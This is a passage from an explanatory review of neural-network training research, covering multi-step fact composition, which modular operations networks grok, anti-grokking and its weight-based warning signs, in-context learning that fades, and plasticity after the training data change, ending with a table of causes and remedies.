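Kohli and colleagues tested longer chains in a separate experiment with 200 entities. They trained networks with shared weights on questions of up to 12 steps. For comparison, asking for the birthplace of Anna's mother's teacher's sister takes four steps. The best networks could answer questions of up to 19 steps if they made more passes through their layers than in training. With the same number of passes as in training, they did poorly on questions longer than 12 steps, and with too many passes their accuracy fell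 again.

This is good evidence that the networks could reuse a step, but they had practised every fact in those chains. The networks He and colleagues tested could not yet use new facts in the second position. No network in these studies passed all four tests. For ordinary transformers, the evidence on composition supports only the narrower claim that they learn to combine facts in the positions where they have practised using them.

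## When does longer training add nothing, or undo what was learned?

Longer training alone didn't teach ordinary transformers to combine isolated facts. On some arithmetic tasks, networks fail even when the training set contains almost the whole table. In other experiments, a network learns something useful and then loses it as training continues.

### Operations that networks don't learn

Power and colleagues trained their transformer on the operation

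x³ + xy² + y modulo 97

with up to 95% of the table in the training set. It memorised the training data but had not generalised by step 100,000, whatever the share.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* suggests which operations networks can learn. The paper proposes that a network with one hidden layer reaches 100% held-out accuracy on any operation of the form

h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) modulo p

where g₁, g₂ and h each turn one number into another. The network can then relabel each input separately, add the results as in modular addition, and relabel the sum. The operation (4x + y²)³ has this form, since x becomes 4x, y becomes y², and h cubes their sum. Adding the term xy breaks the form, because the effect of x then depends on y in a way that separate relabelling can't capture.

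To test this, the researchers trained networks on half of each table, with and without an extra term that breaks the form:

| Operation modulo 97 | Held-out accuracy | Extra term | Held-out accuracy with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | + xy | 2.27% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | − x² | 3.93% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | − y | 72.32% |

Training accuracy was 100% in all six cases. Memorised answers could explain the 72%. Modulo 97, the numbers 1, 35 and 61 all have the same cube, and every other nonzero number also shares its cube with two others. An unseen equation therefore has two equivalents with a different x and the same answer. With half the table used for training, there is a 75% chance that the training set contains at least one of them. Modulo 23, where all cubes differ, accuracy on the same operation was only 2.64%.

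The proposal hasn't been proved yet, and it doesn't cover everything networks can learn. Power and colleagues' transformer generalised on an operation that gives x/y if y is odd and x − y if y is even. In this operation's table, each column (one value of y) contains every answer exactly once. If such a table had the proposed form, any two columns would match in every row or in none. But the columns for y = 2 and y = 3 match at x = 3, where both give 1, and differ at x = 0, so the table doesn't have that form.

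Networks can also compute polynomials that they don't learn from training. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives weights for a network that calculates each term separately and then adds the terms. The network correctly computes 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³ modulo 97 for every pair of inputs, while standard networks fail to learn this polynomial. But it has more layers than the networks in the training experiments, so it doesn't show that their design could have represented the polynomial.

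### What a failed run can prove

Power and colleagues chose their training settings by testing modular addition and products in S5. On S5, the network generalised only when the learning rate was within a roughly tenfold range. Their failure on the polynomial could therefore have come from unsuitable settings or too few steps. The paired experiments in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* are stronger evidence, because each pair used the same network and settings, and the researchers report that tuning the settings made no real difference.

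Too little training data can also make a learnable operation look unlearnable. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), transformers trained on 30% of the table learned a + b modulo 97 but reached only 3.1% accuracy on 2a + b. For 2a + b, they reached 9.0% with 40% of the table and generalised with 50%. Since 2a + b has the learnable form, the failures at 30% and 40% are not evidence that a transformer cannot learn it.

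Showing that a network would never generalise requires a separate argument, such as Ootani's accuracy limits for addition tables with missing rows. No such argument exists for x³ + xy² + y. A network trained on 95% of the table is unlikely to fail for lack of information, so the cause is probably how networks learn.

### Anti-grokking

Most grokking experiments end soon after the network generalises. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained for much longer and found that test accuracy later fell while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call "anti-grokking". The training set stays the same throughout, unlike in ungrokking, where a network loses the rule after its training set shrinks.

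Their network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. It learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images, without weight decay and with starting weights 8 times the usual size. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about 1 million. By 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the training set, accuracy had fallen to about 50%.

Prakash and Martin (2026) report further runs in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. When they multiplied the starting weights by 4 instead of 8, average test accuracy fell from 89% after the network generalised to 62% later on. For a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, it fell from 97% to 68%. The networks still kept much of what they had learned, since guessing would score 10% on digits and under 1% on addition, although the paper's abstract describes the fall as a collapse back to chance.

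The transformer's embeddings changed more than its accuracy did. Before generalisation, three frequencies accounted for about 28% of the variation in the embeddings. Their share rose to 89% when the network generalised, then fell to 12% later, when test accuracy was 60%. But even then, the network's scores, averaged over all sums, favoured the right answer, and the same three frequencies dominated those scores.

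Prakash and Martin describe this as catastrophic forgetting. The averaged scores could also mean that the rotation algorithm survives but the rest of the network increasingly interferes with it. Keeping only the three frequencies and remeasuring accuracy, much as Nanda and colleagues did with their transformer, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Weight decay largely prevented the collapse on digits. With weight decay set to 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then stayed close to that level for a long time. This decay is weak: a weight that gets no gradient from the data still keeps about 37% of its size after 200,000 steps. But over 10 million steps, even weak decay can shrink such weights a great deal.

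### A warning sign in the weights

Prakash and Martin propose a way to detect anti-grokking without any training or test data. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Take the table of weights and shuffle all its entries at random. This destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps their values.
2. Calculate how strongly the shuffled table stretches inputs in different directions.
3. Compare the result with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range expected for a table of ordinary random numbers.
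4. Count the directions that lie far above this range. Prakash and Martin call these "correlation traps".

Because shuffling removes the arrangement, a trap has to come from the weights' values. By the formula in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, a single weight in the first layer of the digit network can produce a trap if it is about 42 times the typical size. After the collapse, that layer contained a weight of −14.78, while most were near zero. Looking for unusually large weights might therefore give much the same warning.

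In the digit network without weight decay, neither hidden layer had traps before or during generalisation. After the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. With weight decay, the first layer had two and the second had one. Test accuracy had barely fallen in that case, so traps can appear without a serious loss of accuracy.

The proposed warning sign has also changed from paper to paper. In 2025, the main signal was α, which describes how the strengths of a layer's patterns are distributed. A value below 2 was supposed to indicate the collapse. But average α rose from 2.0 to 3.9 in the modular-addition transformer, so the next paper made traps the main signal. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, then reported that some traps are harmless. To identify the harmful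 ones, they now also test how traps affect the network's outputs on random inputs.

That paper also reports anti-grokking in a GPT-2 network trained on two-step questions, so the late fall in accuracy has now been reported on three tasks. But the same two researchers wrote all three papers, and no one else appears to have replicated the results. Martin also develops WeightWatcher, the software that detects the traps, and works for a consulting firm. The researchers found traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models too, but that alone doesn't show that those models perform worse.

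Rounding in the softmax can't explain the collapse on digits, because the network used squared loss. This doesn't rule out rounding as an explanation for the transformer if it used cross-entropy, the usual loss for that task.

The optimiser is another possible cause. Because AdamW rescales gradients, it can keep taking fairly large steps even when the training error is almost zero. Over millions of steps, small random differences between batches could push some weights far from zero. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent, or with a learning rate that falls over time, would test this.

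### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is the ability to use examples in the input without changing the weights. For instance, a language model can continue a made-up code after seeing a few examples of it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that this ability can appear in small transformers and later disappear. (A different Singh led the distillation experiments.)

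The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store each character's label in its weights.

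To test for in-context learning, Singh and colleagues showed the network examples of two characters, and labelled one character 0 and the other 1 at random. Memorised labels don't help with this task, and guessing scores 50%. Accuracy rose well above 50%, then gradually fell while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had ended after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so its results did not include the decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

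The researchers tested what affects this decline:

- **Depth.** Making the network deeper had no consistent effect.
- **Width.** Wider networks reached a higher peak and lost the ability more slowly.
- **Data.** More characters also raised the peak and slowed the decline. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed both, but with very uneven frequencies, in-context learning never appeared.
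- **Regularisation.** A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline for as long as the runs lasted. When the penalty was too strong, the decline returned.

Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. The effect of the penalty suggests that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm than memorising labels does. This fits Varma and colleagues' idea that weight decay favours efficient circuits.

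In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of a smaller, two-layer transformer and found that it ended up relying on both memory and the labels in its input. For example, if it had learned that a character has label 24, it would answer 24 when that label appeared anywhere in the input, even next to the wrong image, but it did little better than guessing when the label was absent.

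To see which strategy controlled the answers, the researchers swapped the labels of the two characters in the input. The swap changes the answers of a network that learns from the input, but not those of one that uses memorised labels. At first, the network's answers mostly changed with the swap, but by the end of training they never did.

Most of this change happened in the first layer. Its attention heads had passed information from each image to the label after it, but later each token attended mainly to itself. The second layer kept copying labels from the input in much the same way. When the researchers took versions of the network from after the initial plateau and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the shift between strategies.

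The two strategies therefore share the second layer. Singh and colleagues argue that in-context learning emerges quickly only because the slower strategy helps to build this layer. The slower strategy then replaces in-context learning. In-context learning persisted when the example in the input was the same image that the network had to label, rather than another drawing of the same character. This is probably because identical images are easier to match, so relying on memorised labels no longer has an advantage.

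Neither study tested large language models. The 2023 paper suggests that natural language may delay the effect, because it contains many different words with very uneven frequencies. But the experiments show that a network can lose a useful ability even while its training loss falls. Once another strategy fits the training data at least as well, the network can lose the first one without increasing its training loss.

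### When the training data change

Training on earlier data can also make a network less able to reduce its training loss on new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a related problem, primacy bias, early training makes a network generalise worse on later data than a new network would.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* proposes that grokking and recovery from primacy bias depend on the same process, in which a network replaces its existing features with better ones. The existing features come from the random starting weights in grokking and from earlier training in primacy bias.

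The paper focuses on the effective learning rate, which measures the size of each update relative to the weights. For optimisers such as Adam, it is roughly

effective learning rate = learning rate / weight norm

Doubling the weight norm halves the effective rate. A network with large weights can therefore train for a long time while its features hardly change.

The researchers tested this on addition modulo 117, training transformers on 20% of the table. Periodically rescaling the weights to keep their norm nearly constant made the transformers generalise quickly and consistently. Without rescaling, they needed strong weight decay to do so. But a high effective rate wasn't always enough. When the researchers added LayerNorm, the rescaled networks failed to generalise until weight decay also reduced LayerNorm's scale parameters.

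In another test, the researchers trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 produced grokking, but 0.001 did not. A long plateau can therefore mean that the learning rate is too low to change the features, and raising it enough can end the plateau.

The same method worked on small photographs. The researchers trained image networks on 10% or 50% of CIFAR10 for 70 epochs, then on the full set for another 70. When they raised the learning rate for the second stage and kept the weight norm from growing, these networks reached the same accuracy as networks trained on all the images from the start. When they didn't control the norm, updates of similar size changed the features less, and accuracy was lower.

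In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate helped on some Atari games but made training unstable on others. Raising it repeatedly early on and then keeping it low worked better in runs where the network updated once per step of play rather than once every four steps. The low phase matters because large updates can also destroy useful features.

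### Causes and remedies

| Failure and likely cause | How it shows | More steps | Data | Regularisation | Architecture or training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examples don't determine the rule | Perfect training accuracy, poor held-out accuracy | No | More coverage helps | Can't replace missing information | Helps only if it builds in knowledge of the task |
| The operation is hard to learn from training | The same, even with most of the table | Not in the runs so far | 95% of the table wasn't enough for one polynomial | No effect found | Hand-set weights work; training remains unsolved |
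| A fact is available at only one step of a composition | Fails when the isolated fact comes second | No | Examples that use the fact as the second step | Gives no reason to store a second copy | Sharing weights across layers helps |
| The training set shrinks (ungrokking) | The network loses a rule it had learned | No | Keep enough examples | Changing the strength of decay makes little difference | Untested |
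| Weight decay is too strong | Training accuracy stays low | No | Doesn't address the cause | Weaken the decay | Depends on the optimiser |
| Rounding stops learning (softmax collapse) | Held-out accuracy stops improving | No | More data delays it | Can help by limiting the scores | A corrected softmax or another loss function |
| Anti-grokking, cause unknown | Test accuracy falls after its peak while training accuracy stays perfect | Makes it worse | Untested | Weak decay largely prevented it on digits | Stopping at the peak avoids it |
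| Another strategy replaces in-context learning | The network ignores new labels in its input | Makes it worse | More classes delay it; identical images prevented it | A moderate penalty prevented it in the tests | Greater width slows it; depth has no clear effect |
| Early features persist after the data change | Worse results on new data than a new network gets | Not if updates remain too small | More new data alone doesn't close the gap | Limiting the weight norm helps | Raise the learning rate, then lower it |
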